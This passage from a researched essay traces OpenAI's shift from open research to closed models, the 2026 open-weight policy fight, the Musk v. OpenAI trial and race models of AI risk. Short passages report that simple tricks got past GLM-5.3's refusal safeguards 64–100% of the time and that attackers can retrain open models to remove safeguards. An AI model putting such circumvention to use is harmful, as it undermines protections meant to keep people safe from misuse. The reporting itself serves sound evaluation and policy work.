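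This is encouraging for the founders' original hope, because no single company has had the technology to itself. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute still considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). But most of the strong open models come from China, whose government could restrict them. Webster notes that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech.

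That month the debate became a political fight in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and some officials were considering limits on Chinese models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compared open weights to the open-source software that runs most of the internet. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reported that 77 organisations had signed it. OpenAI and Google signed, although they mainly sell access to closed models, and Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that refused, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

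In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), denied wanting a ban on open models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thought it irrelevant whether that government released its models. Alexander had said little about this danger in 2015, when he trusted the American government to deal with any monopoly. Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia, which led the letter, sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic competes with those models.

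The best recent test case is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. Z.ai had delayed the release for safety reasons, which a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done before (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious requests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested those protections for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same tricks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a US government centre separately found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

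Anthropic had announced a model with similar abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier and given it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Withholding the model did not prevent the ability from spreading, but it gave defenders some useful time. The delay was close to the six months that Bostrom had imagined a careful developer might need for safety work. A lead that short would leave almost no room for the work to take longer than expected.

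GLM-5.3 also gives some support to Altman's argument that good users of AI can hold off bad ones. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the model too. *開放權重之爭* (knightmare, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese technology site, relays a report that the AI company Hugging Face used a Z.ai model to investigate an attack because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish its defenders from attackers. That account is second-hand, and one case cannot show which side gains more. Attackers benefit because nobody can close their accounts or take the model back once they have downloaded it.

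Most of this evidence concerns people misusing AI, whereas Alexander was mainly afraid of an AI that nobody controls. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that downloadable models are not capable enough to start improving themselves, and that the people who download them lack the computing power to do it. danielms works for a company that serves open models, so the conclusion is convenient, but Hibbard made the same point about computing power in 2016. If danielms is right, a hard takeoff would most likely begin inside a leading laboratory, with a model the public had never seen. Keeping the weights secret would do little to prevent that, and outsiders would benefit more if laboratories disclosed what their unreleased models can do.

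## What OpenAI shared and what it kept back

In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked Greg Brockman whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted a reply and sent it to Musk on 21 March, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that OpenAI would always do whatever seemed likely to benefit the world most. It was giving its research away for now, but later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Even then, OpenAI would give away "all the benefits of all of our research" to the world rather than to any one institution. Musk replied "Sounds good" six hours later.

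Within four months of the launch, the founders had told a reporter that their policy was to give away the research for now and the benefits permanently. Danger was the only reason Brockman gave for ever withholding research, and he did not mention cost or competitors. Later that year, he told a Senate subcommittee that the mission was to build safe, advanced AI and ensure that "its benefits are distributed to everyone".

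### Five things a laboratory can share

A laboratory can publish a paper but withhold the code, or release the code but withhold the data. A paper explains a method and code lets other people run it, but they also need the data to repeat the training. A trained model, meaning the finished parameters or "weights", lets them use the result without paying for the training. A laboratory can also share its plans, which outsiders can use to prepare for what it intends to do or to object to it.

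The promise in OpenAI's announcement covered papers, blog posts, code and patents, but not data, trained models or plans. The omission mattered less in 2015 than it would now. AlexNet took about a week to train on two graphics processors, so a student with the paper, the code and the public ImageNet pictures could reproduce it. Training a large language model costs millions of dollars at least, so the paper and the code are of little use to most people without the trained weights. The founders may not have foreseen that the trained model would become the valuable part.

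| | What the founders said | OpenAI up to 2018 | OpenAI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | Researchers "strongly encouraged" to publish | Published most of its research | Publishes safety work and test results, but little on how it trains its best models |
| Code | Encouraged in the announcement; open-source licences promised to the IRS | Released many research tools | Releases tools, but not the training code for its main models |
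| Data | Nothing specific | Released little | Releases some test sets, but not its main training data |
| Trained models | Nothing specific, though Altman told Levy everything would be open source | Released some, including the first GPT | Keeps its best models closed; two open-weight models from 2025 |
| Plans | Nothing in the announcement; in 2017 OpenAI told California it wanted to share them | Published the Charter | Publishes principles and safety policies |

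### The early record

For its first three years, OpenAI mostly kept its promise of open research. In April 2016 it released Gym, a free toolkit for reinforcement learning with a common set of tasks, from balancing a pole to playing Atari games, and a common way to connect a program to them. Gym let researchers compare their algorithms on the same problems, and it became a standard tool in the field. That December it released Universe, which let researchers train programs on more than a thousand games, websites and other applications, but Universe was never as widely adopted. In 2017 OpenAI released Baselines, a set of careful implementations of well-known algorithms, including DeepMind's method for Atari, which other researchers had found hard to reproduce from the papers alone.

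OpenAI also published research that its competitors used. In 2017 it released a paper and code for proximal policy optimisation, a simpler and more stable method of reinforcement learning that it later used to train ChatGPT. The same year, its researchers and DeepMind's wrote a paper on training a program from people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. OpenAI's early papers are hard to count because many had co-authors at universities, but it was a small publisher of research, with about 60 researchers and engineers in 2017.

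OpenAI had no patents to share for years, and its first US patents seem to date from January 2024. In October 2024 it pledged to use its patents only defensively, provided that the other party did not threaten, sue or otherwise harm OpenAI or its users. This is one of the weaker things "shared with the world" could mean, because the pledge gives nobody a licence and OpenAI would be the first to judge what counted as harm.

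OpenAI kept some of its work back even in the open years. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a leading professional at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. OpenAI described the work in blog posts but did not release the program or the system that trained it.

OpenAI made its most testable promise about secrecy on a mission page from about 2017. It wrote that it published at top conferences and open-sourced its research tools. It also wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", though in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private over safety concerns. Unlike the announcement, this gave readers a rule for deciding which secrets were acceptable.

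### From the Charter to GPT-4

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, committed the organization to providing "public goods", which at the time included "publishing most of our AI research". OpenAI expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing in future, and thought that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Its reasons for secrecy were still about danger, but now included "security". OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it would need "substantial resources", but it did not connect this to publishing less.

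GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word and can therefore write text. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only a version about a twelfth of that size. It withheld the training text but listed the websites that had supplied most of it. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk, and it cited the Charter's clause on publishing. Brockman said at the time that he wanted a norm for how a laboratory could decline to share.

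Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. In August two recent computer science graduates released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a 2020 paper, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. The paper gave the model's size, design and mixture of training text, so it was still fairly open as research. But in June OpenAI began selling access through an interface, which let developers use the model without having a copy of it. OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the weights. The first was that the income would help pay for research. The second was that the model was so large that few people other than big companies could run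 it, and the third was that OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. The second reason is reasonable but does not explain the secrecy, since publishing the weights would not make the model harder to run.

In September Microsoft, by then an investor, announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could still use the interface, but only Microsoft could build the underlying model into its own products. Musk tweeted that this seemed like "the opposite of open". The licence is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had told the IRS in 2016 about sharing its research "on a nondiscriminatory basis".

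**GPT-4, March 2023.** OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 ran to about a hundred pages, including the safety supplement, but it withheld the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power and the training method. It described the training data only as text from public sources and text licensed from other companies. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such models as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more pressing reason for the moment, and that safety would matter more in time. When the reporter asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He thought it would soon be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

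In September 2024, OpenAI gave a similar mix of reasons for hiding the raw reasoning of o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its reasons included user experience, the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, and "competitive advantage".

### The open models of 2025

OpenAI still made smaller releases during these years, such as the weights of Whisper, a speech transcription program, in 2022. But it released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and August 2025. That month it released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one came close to o4-mini, one of the company's own paid models, on core reasoning tests. It could run on a single powerful graphics processor, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI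 did not release the training data or code.

The reasons were partly commercial. In the spring, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that startups and developers wanted models they could customise, run on their own machines and use without handing over their data (Willison, 2025). Altman told Fortune (2025) that the aim was "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible", which is closer to how he had talked in 2015.

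Pressure from China had also grown. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its model with a paper explaining how it was made. Days later, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but added that not all his colleagues agreed and that open source was not their highest priority. Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had called OpenAI's early openness a mistake.

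OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely in July because of security concerns. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company explained that an attacker can retrain an open model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking by retraining it, and concluded that the result fell short of its own threshold for high risk. OpenAI had promised this kind of process on its 2017 mission page.

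### What is open in late 2026

The gpt-oss release did not begin a general return to openness. In August 2026, Sina's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：担心人工智能会被少数强势主体掌控* still described OpenAI's best models as closed and the two gpt-oss models as its open ones. Between July and early November, OpenAI listed nine releases on its website, including the GPT-6 family, and described none of them as open-weight. One of the nine offered 100,000 academic researchers free access to OpenAI's most advanced models, but they cannot look inside the models or keep copies of them.

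Altman's public emphasis has moved from publishing research to giving people access to AI. In *Our principles*, a statement from April, Altman (2026) promised to resist letting AI consolidate power "in the hands of the few", nearly the phrase he had used in his draft of the 2015 announcement. He aims to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, and describes doing so through products and services. He doesn't promise to publish research, and he mentions open source only in connection with protecting other people's software from hackers. He does promise to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, so of the five things a laboratory can share, he now commits most clearly to sharing its plans.

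He also calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", though he thinks it led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing each new level of AI so that society can get used to it. This policy addresses Scott Alexander's fear of a sudden jump better than publishing everything would, because OpenAI can watch how people use a model and withdraw it, but the policy also keeps all the control with OpenAI.

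In July, OpenAI and Google were missing from the first 25 signatories of an open letter defending open-weight models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, attributed OpenAI's absence to its plan to sell shares, since its value depended on charging for closed models. Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, reported that both companies signed within days, after coverage had focused on their absence. Signing required very little of OpenAI, because the letter opposed restrictions on open models and did not oblige anyone to release one.

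### How other laboratories changed

Google became less open in much the same way, though it had made no promise of open research. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design that all GPT models use. In 2022 they described PaLM, Google's largest language model, in detail. But in May 2023, two months after OpenAI's GPT-4 report, Google withheld the size and most of the training details of PaLM 2. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months. Google keeps its best Gemini models closed but has released smaller open-weight models, called Gemma, since 2024.

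Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has never released an open-weight model, as Masnick notes. It publishes a good deal of safety research, but wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities work, to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI said in its Charter that it expected to adopt a similar policy, but Anthropic had one almost from the start. Amodei wants safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

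Meta, by contrast, began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, although the licence required the very largest companies to ask permission. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg called for lower barriers to open models in the United States as Meta released a new one and promised more, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). In October Meta released a much larger one, with 816 billion parameters, which can run on a powerful desktop computer, according to the company's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Zuckerberg, who had mocked Musk's fears in 2016, now argues that open source gives people power and prevents its concentration, the same case on which Musk and Altman founded OpenAI.

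On 1 September, the top four models in one widely used ranking were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla estimates that the open models are about four months behind the closed ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August were open-weight, and seven of those came from Chinese developers. Mozilla campaigns for openness, and OpenRouter's customers are a small and unusual part of the market, so these figures probably make open models look somewhat more competitive than they are.

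| Developer | Weights of its best models | Other open-weight models | Early promise of openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Closed | Two language models in 2025 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | Gemma, since 2024 | No |
| Anthropic | Closed | None | No |
| Meta | Some released | Llama, since 2023 | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Mostly released | Many | Varies |

OpenAI is not the only developer that is secretive about its training data. Mozilla examined sixteen well-known open releases and found that even these all lacked the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland showed that fuller disclosure is possible by releasing its model's weights, data and training code together, but hardly any company does this.

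By the middle of 2023, most American laboratories were hiding how their best models worked, but OpenAI started early. Its decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 was unusual enough to cause controversy, and its GPT-4 report came out before Google's similar one. OpenAI also released fewer language models than Google or Meta between 2020 and the summer of 2025.

### A planned narrowing or a broken promise

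OpenAI has argued that it always meant to share less as it got closer to AGI, while Musk says it promised openness and dropped it for money. If OpenAI was following a plan, its warnings should have come before the investors, each new restriction should have followed a rise in danger, and it should eventually have released models that proved harmless. If it was mainly after money, the restrictions should have followed its need for income, and openness should have returned when it was good for business.

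Altman expected in June 2015 to hold some work back, and Brockman told a fact-checker much the same nine months later. OpenAI then said so publicly in its 2017 mission page and the Charter, before the for-profit company existed. The founders were already negotiating over a for-profit in the summer of 2017, so the Charter is weaker evidence of early warning than the emails. But the emails of 2015 and 2016 show that the founders had not all agreed to publish everything forever.

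GPT-2 is the best evidence that OpenAI had a plan for what to share and what to keep back. OpenAI gave a safety reason for withholding the full model, released it in stages while watching for misuse, and published all of it nine months later. It had little to gain commercially from waiting. Its testing of gpt-oss for dangerous abilities and its continued publishing of safety research also fit such a plan.

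GPT-3 does not fit well with the plan Brockman described, which allowed OpenAI to withhold work only for safety reasons. OpenAI stopped selling the original version in January 2024 but has apparently never released its weights. Danger cannot explain this, because by August 2025 anyone could download a far more capable model from OpenAI. Other possible reasons are unrelated to safety. OpenAI may worry about revealing its methods, or about copyright lawsuits, since people could search a public model for text it had memorised. It may also just not have made the effort.

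The reasons OpenAI gave for withholding details of GPT-4 are more damaging to the claim that it was following its original plan. It cited competition, which Sutskever said mattered more at the time than safety. He also called the earlier openness a mistake, although in 2016 he had thought that sharing everything was definitely right in the short term. People carrying out a plan do not usually say that its first stage was wrong. The timing of the gpt-oss release also fits a commercial explanation. Under the original plan, OpenAI should have shared less as its models improved, but it released more after a competitor had embarrassed it. In its defence, the models it released were well behind its best.

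The founders planned to become more secretive for safety reasons, but much of OpenAI's later secrecy was for commercial reasons. That conflicts with the 2017 promise not to keep information private "for private benefit". OpenAI could reply that it needs the income to pursue its mission, so the benefit is not really private. That answer was stronger when OpenAI was only a charity, because since 2019 part of the profit has belonged to investors.

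OpenAI has also not kept its promise to give away "all the benefits" of its research, if the promise is taken literally. Brockman had told Wired's fact-checker that the benefits would go to the world "rather than any one institution". OpenAI wrote in 2024 that hundreds of millions of people used its free version, which is a real benefit to them. But it sells its best service, and most of the company now belongs to investors and employees.

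## Whether the founders made a binding promise

Musk sued to hold OpenAI's founders to an agreement he says they made. He says he gave about $38 million on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and share its technology. OpenAI answered that his gifts came without conditions. The trial, held in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, ended without a decision on who was right.

### From a founding agreement to a charitable trust

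Musk sued in state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and sued again in federal court in August. His case centred on a "founding agreement" with Altman and Brockman. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* points out that such an agreement would be unusual, because donors often sign agreements with charities about how their money will be used, but Musk was claiming a contract among individuals to create a charity.

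Musk had no written contract. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had put in tens of millions of dollars without one. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that Musk and Altman's relationship had been "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported.

The judge dismissed the claim that the founders had made an express contract. Musk could still argue that their conduct implied one, but when the court made him choose in October 2025, he dropped that argument and kept his claim of unjust enrichment, which was that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. OpenAI told the court that Musk had offered "no facts, only evasion" when questioned under oath about the contract. His answers are redacted in the public copy of OpenAI's motion, so outsiders cannot check this description.

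Only two of Musk's 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to trial. The court had dismissed many of the others, and just before the trial the judge granted Musk's request to streamline the remaining claims, according to Fortune (2026). The main question about the founding was therefore whether his gifts came with terms.

### Gifts with conditions and gifts without

In a charitable trust, somebody hands over property for a charitable purpose and the recipient has a legal duty to use it for that purpose. California law requires property, a charitable purpose and some sign that the donor intended to create a trust, as the judge explained in her ruling of 15 January 2026 (FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026)). A gift for an organisation's general purposes does not create a trust. For example, a hospital can spend an unrestricted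 gift of a million dollars on anything within its mission, but if the donor gives the money to support medical research, the hospital holds it in trust for research.

A California case from 2005 gives an example of a clear condition. A foundation paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support basic scientific research. If the university did not meet the terms, the money would go to another medical school. The foundation sued because it thought the university had not appointed anyone suitable, and the court let the case proceed.

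Musk's terms were less definite. In a sworn pretrial deposition, he named two: that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. OpenAI objected that these merely restated its public mission. Every charity must follow its stated purposes, so if that duty alone made a gift conditional, any donor could sue to enforce the mission. California normally leaves such enforcement to its attorney general, who had refused to let Musk sue in the state's name.

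OpenAI also pointed out that it had reported no restricted donations in its tax filings and audited accounts, and that Musk could have read these documents but never objected. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tax instructions OpenAI cited count a donation as restricted only if its conditions are narrower than the purposes in the charity's own articles. A condition that matched those purposes would not have shown up on the form.

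Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's main objection. She thought a donor could create a trust by giving on the condition that a nonprofit, open-source organisation stay that way, just as a donor can create one for medical research at a hospital that already does research. She also ruled that Musk could sue even though his money had passed through donor-advised funds and YC Org.

But she concluded only that there was a "genuine dispute" about whether Musk had attached the two terms. A judge deciding whether a case needs a trial has to read the evidence in the way that most favours the side resisting dismissal, which here was Musk. Ten months earlier, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, she had called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

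Her summary of the founding is also slightly more favorable to Musk than the certificate of incorporation is. She wrote that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" but left out the certificate's next two words, "when applicable".

### What the founders swore to, and what they wrote in 2015

Musk testified that the nonprofit form had been non-negotiable and that he had wanted an open-source opposite to Google. Altman and Brockman disputed his claims in court. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that no testimony or document showed that Musk's gifts were restricted or that OpenAI's leaders had committed to keeping the business a nonprofit (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, 2026). She described Musk as a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates" and said that every other important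 witness supported Altman.

That lawyer's summary was slightly overstated. The founders did make written commitments, in the certificate of incorporation and elsewhere, but no document seems to tie those commitments to Musk's money.

| Alleged promise | Evidence for it from the time | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI would stay a nonprofit | The founders created a charity, and Musk asked for one with no company attached | The announcement contains no promise to stay one; Musk had suggested a company days before he asked for a charity |
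| OpenAI would open-source its technology | The certificate; Altman's interview with Steven Levy | "When applicable"; Altman's plan of June 2015; Sutskever's email of January 2016 |
| Nobody would use OpenAI for private gain | The certificate dedicates all its property to charity | The certificate does not forbid a for-profit subsidiary |

The documents weaken Musk's case most on open source. In June 2015 he accepted Altman's plan to hold some work back, and in January 2016 he accepted Sutskever's proposal to become less open over time. About eight weeks after that, he agreed to pay $20 million a year. It is hard to believe he gave the money on condition that OpenAI open-source everything. He could have meant a looser condition, such as sharing whatever was sensible to share, but that would have left OpenAI a lot of room to decide what to share.

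Musk has a stronger case on the nonprofit form, because by late November 2015 he was plainly asking for a charity. But he could ask for a charity, and even get one, without making his gifts conditional on its never starting a business. Vishal Sikka of Infosys wrote within days of the launch that he would support the laboratory only if openness was a fundamental requirement. Musk does not seem to have written anything as plain about his own gifts, though his warning to Altman about donated computing time shows he knew that terms mattered. He may have expected his seat on the board to protect his interests instead.

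The third promise may be the best documented. *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the March 2025 order in which Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Altman and Brockman "made foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She was explaining why an order against OpenAI would have been fair if a trust existed, and did not find that one did.

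Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that OpenAI's founding charter also required it to put safety first, Bloomberg reported. Safety was not one of the two terms Musk had listed. Altman's June 2015 plan stressed safety, but the original certificate does not mention it, and the April 2018 Charter came after Musk had given OpenAI most of the money he contributed.

### How far to trust testimony given ten years later

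The witnesses had a lot at stake, since Musk owned a competing company, xAI, and was asking the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs and undo OpenAI's restructuring. Even an honest witness would struggle to separate what the founders agreed in 2015 from ten years of argument about it. For example, Musk said that a quarrel with Larry Page led to OpenAI, but the quarrel that reporters confirmed came after Altman had proposed the project.

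Some testimony is still useful. Musk's acknowledgement that no contract set terms for his donations is believable because it hurt his case. Witnesses can also describe conversations that nobody wrote down, and the founders often spoke by phone. So the absence of a condition from the emails doesn't prove that nobody stated one, particularly as lawyers chose many of the emails now public.

When two people remember an unrecorded conversation differently, a jury mostly has to decide whom to believe. Molo therefore questioned Altman's credibility, reminding the jurors that OpenAI's board had dismissed him in 2023 and telling them that the defendants could not win unless the jurors trusted him. But Musk had to prove that the terms existed, so a juror who disbelieved Altman's denial would still have needed a reason to believe Musk.

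Brockman's private notes from 2017 are more revealing than most of the testimony, because he wrote them for himself. After the quarrel that September over a for-profit company, Altman told Musk he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Musk's aide Shivon Zilis. In November, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He wrote that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later (running a for-profit company with a stated public benefit), "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk.

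The notes make the 2017 assurances look unreliable and suggest that Brockman felt he owed Musk something, but they are much weaker evidence of a promise made in 2015. Brockman wrote as if he could still decline to say he was committed, which is odd if he thought he had been bound for two years. The notes mattered most to Musk's fraud claims, which he dropped before the trial.

Some evidence also comes from outside OpenAI. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, read about Altman's commercial plans and wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. He wrote that he couldn't "ideologically" imagine that they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was not writing with a lawsuit in mind, and his reaction shows how an informed reader understood the founding, but he was guessing at the donors' motives. Microsoft's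 lawyer told The American Lawyer (2026) that the company was never told of conditions on Musk's gifts and that its own extensive checks had found none.

### A verdict about timing

The verdict form had eight questions, and the first ones were about whether Musk had sued too late, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). He filed the federal case in August 2024. The charitable-trust claim had a three-year limit, so he would lose it if he had discovered the alleged breach, or should have, before August 2021.

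Musk said he understood what had happened only in 2023, when Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment. OpenAI replied that he had known far earlier. He had testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was "being swindled", and Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him too little, for example about how much of the nonprofit's staff and technology had moved to the for-profit.

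On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously, in less than two hours, that both claims were filed too late. The jury was only advisory, so the decision was up to the judge. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and dismissed the case, including the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its duties, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

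The jury did not decide whether the founders had made a binding promise or whether anyone had broken one. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form. A donor with a clear written condition could have lost in the same way by waiting too long to sue.

The jury found only that Musk's claims were late, and the court did not decide whether they had merit, but both sides have read more into the verdict. OpenAI's lawyers told The American Lawyer that they had used Musk's own interest in a for-profit to show both that his claims were late and that they lacked merit, and that "the jury agreed". Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality", which is roughly right, but added that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing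 a charity".

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date on which his time to sue ran out was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If Musk won there, the Ninth Circuit would most likely send the case back to the lower court, which would then have to decide what the founders promised in 2015.

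## What theory says about adding a competitor

The trial did not settle what the founders had promised, and even a full verdict would not have shown whether starting the laboratory made the world safer. In May 2015 Altman assumed that if somebody was going to build AGI, it would help to have a developer other than Google in the race. Most of the small mathematical literature on this question suggests that an extra competitor makes disaster more likely. The exceptions depend on what kind of competitor joins and how dangerous a lone developer would be.

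### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI launched, presents the best-known model. In it, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a skill c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

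A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, the gaps in skill are mostly too wide for a team to close by skipping precautions.

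Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero at complete safety.

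### Two teams, then three

Suppose µ and e are both 1. Two teams then each settle on a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team lowered its safety by another percentage point, it would gain 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from its better chance of winning and lose 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005 from the added danger, so it has no reason to lower it further.

When a third team joins, the gain from that cut is still 0.005. But each team now expects to win only a third of the time, so the expected loss from the cut falls to about 0.0033, which is less than the gain. All three keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 1/3, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. The newcomer is no more reckless than the others, but its entry makes the original two less careful because each is now less likely to be the one whose shortcuts matter.

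Each further team adds less risk, with a fourth bringing the total to 75% and a fifth to 80%. The largest jump is from one team to two, because a lone team has nobody to beat and would choose complete safety. This is awkward for OpenAI's founders, because the closer Google was to a monopoly, the more harm the model predicts from challenging it.

If each team knows its own skill x but not its rivals', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. For example, if two bitter rivals have skills of 0.8 and 0.5, the winner's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. A newcomer with a skill of 0.7 would shrink the lead to 0.1 and raise the risk to 90%, but one with a skill of 0.4 would change nothing. So in this version, a new laboratory affects the risk only if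 it is more skilled than the current runner-up.

The table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams and then with three, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Importance of skill and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% → 67% | 67% → 75% | 67% → 75% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 (skill matters more) | 0% → 33% | 33% → 50% | 42% → 53% |
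| µ = 1, e = 0.5 (less enmity) | 0% → 33% | 56% → 63% | 42% → 53% |

Adding a third team raises the risk in every cell of the table, but not in every possible case. When teams know only their own skill, e is 1 and µ is above about 5, a third team makes the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of three is rarely weak. The risk in these cases is already small, however. At µ = 10, the third team lowers it from 1.3% to 0.7%.

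Enmity can matter more than the number of teams. Three teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer than two with an enmity of 1, whatever they know about one another. A newcomer could therefore lower the risk if it made the whole field friendlier. OpenAI's launch seems to have done the opposite, since it infuriated Hassabis.

### Luck, position and time

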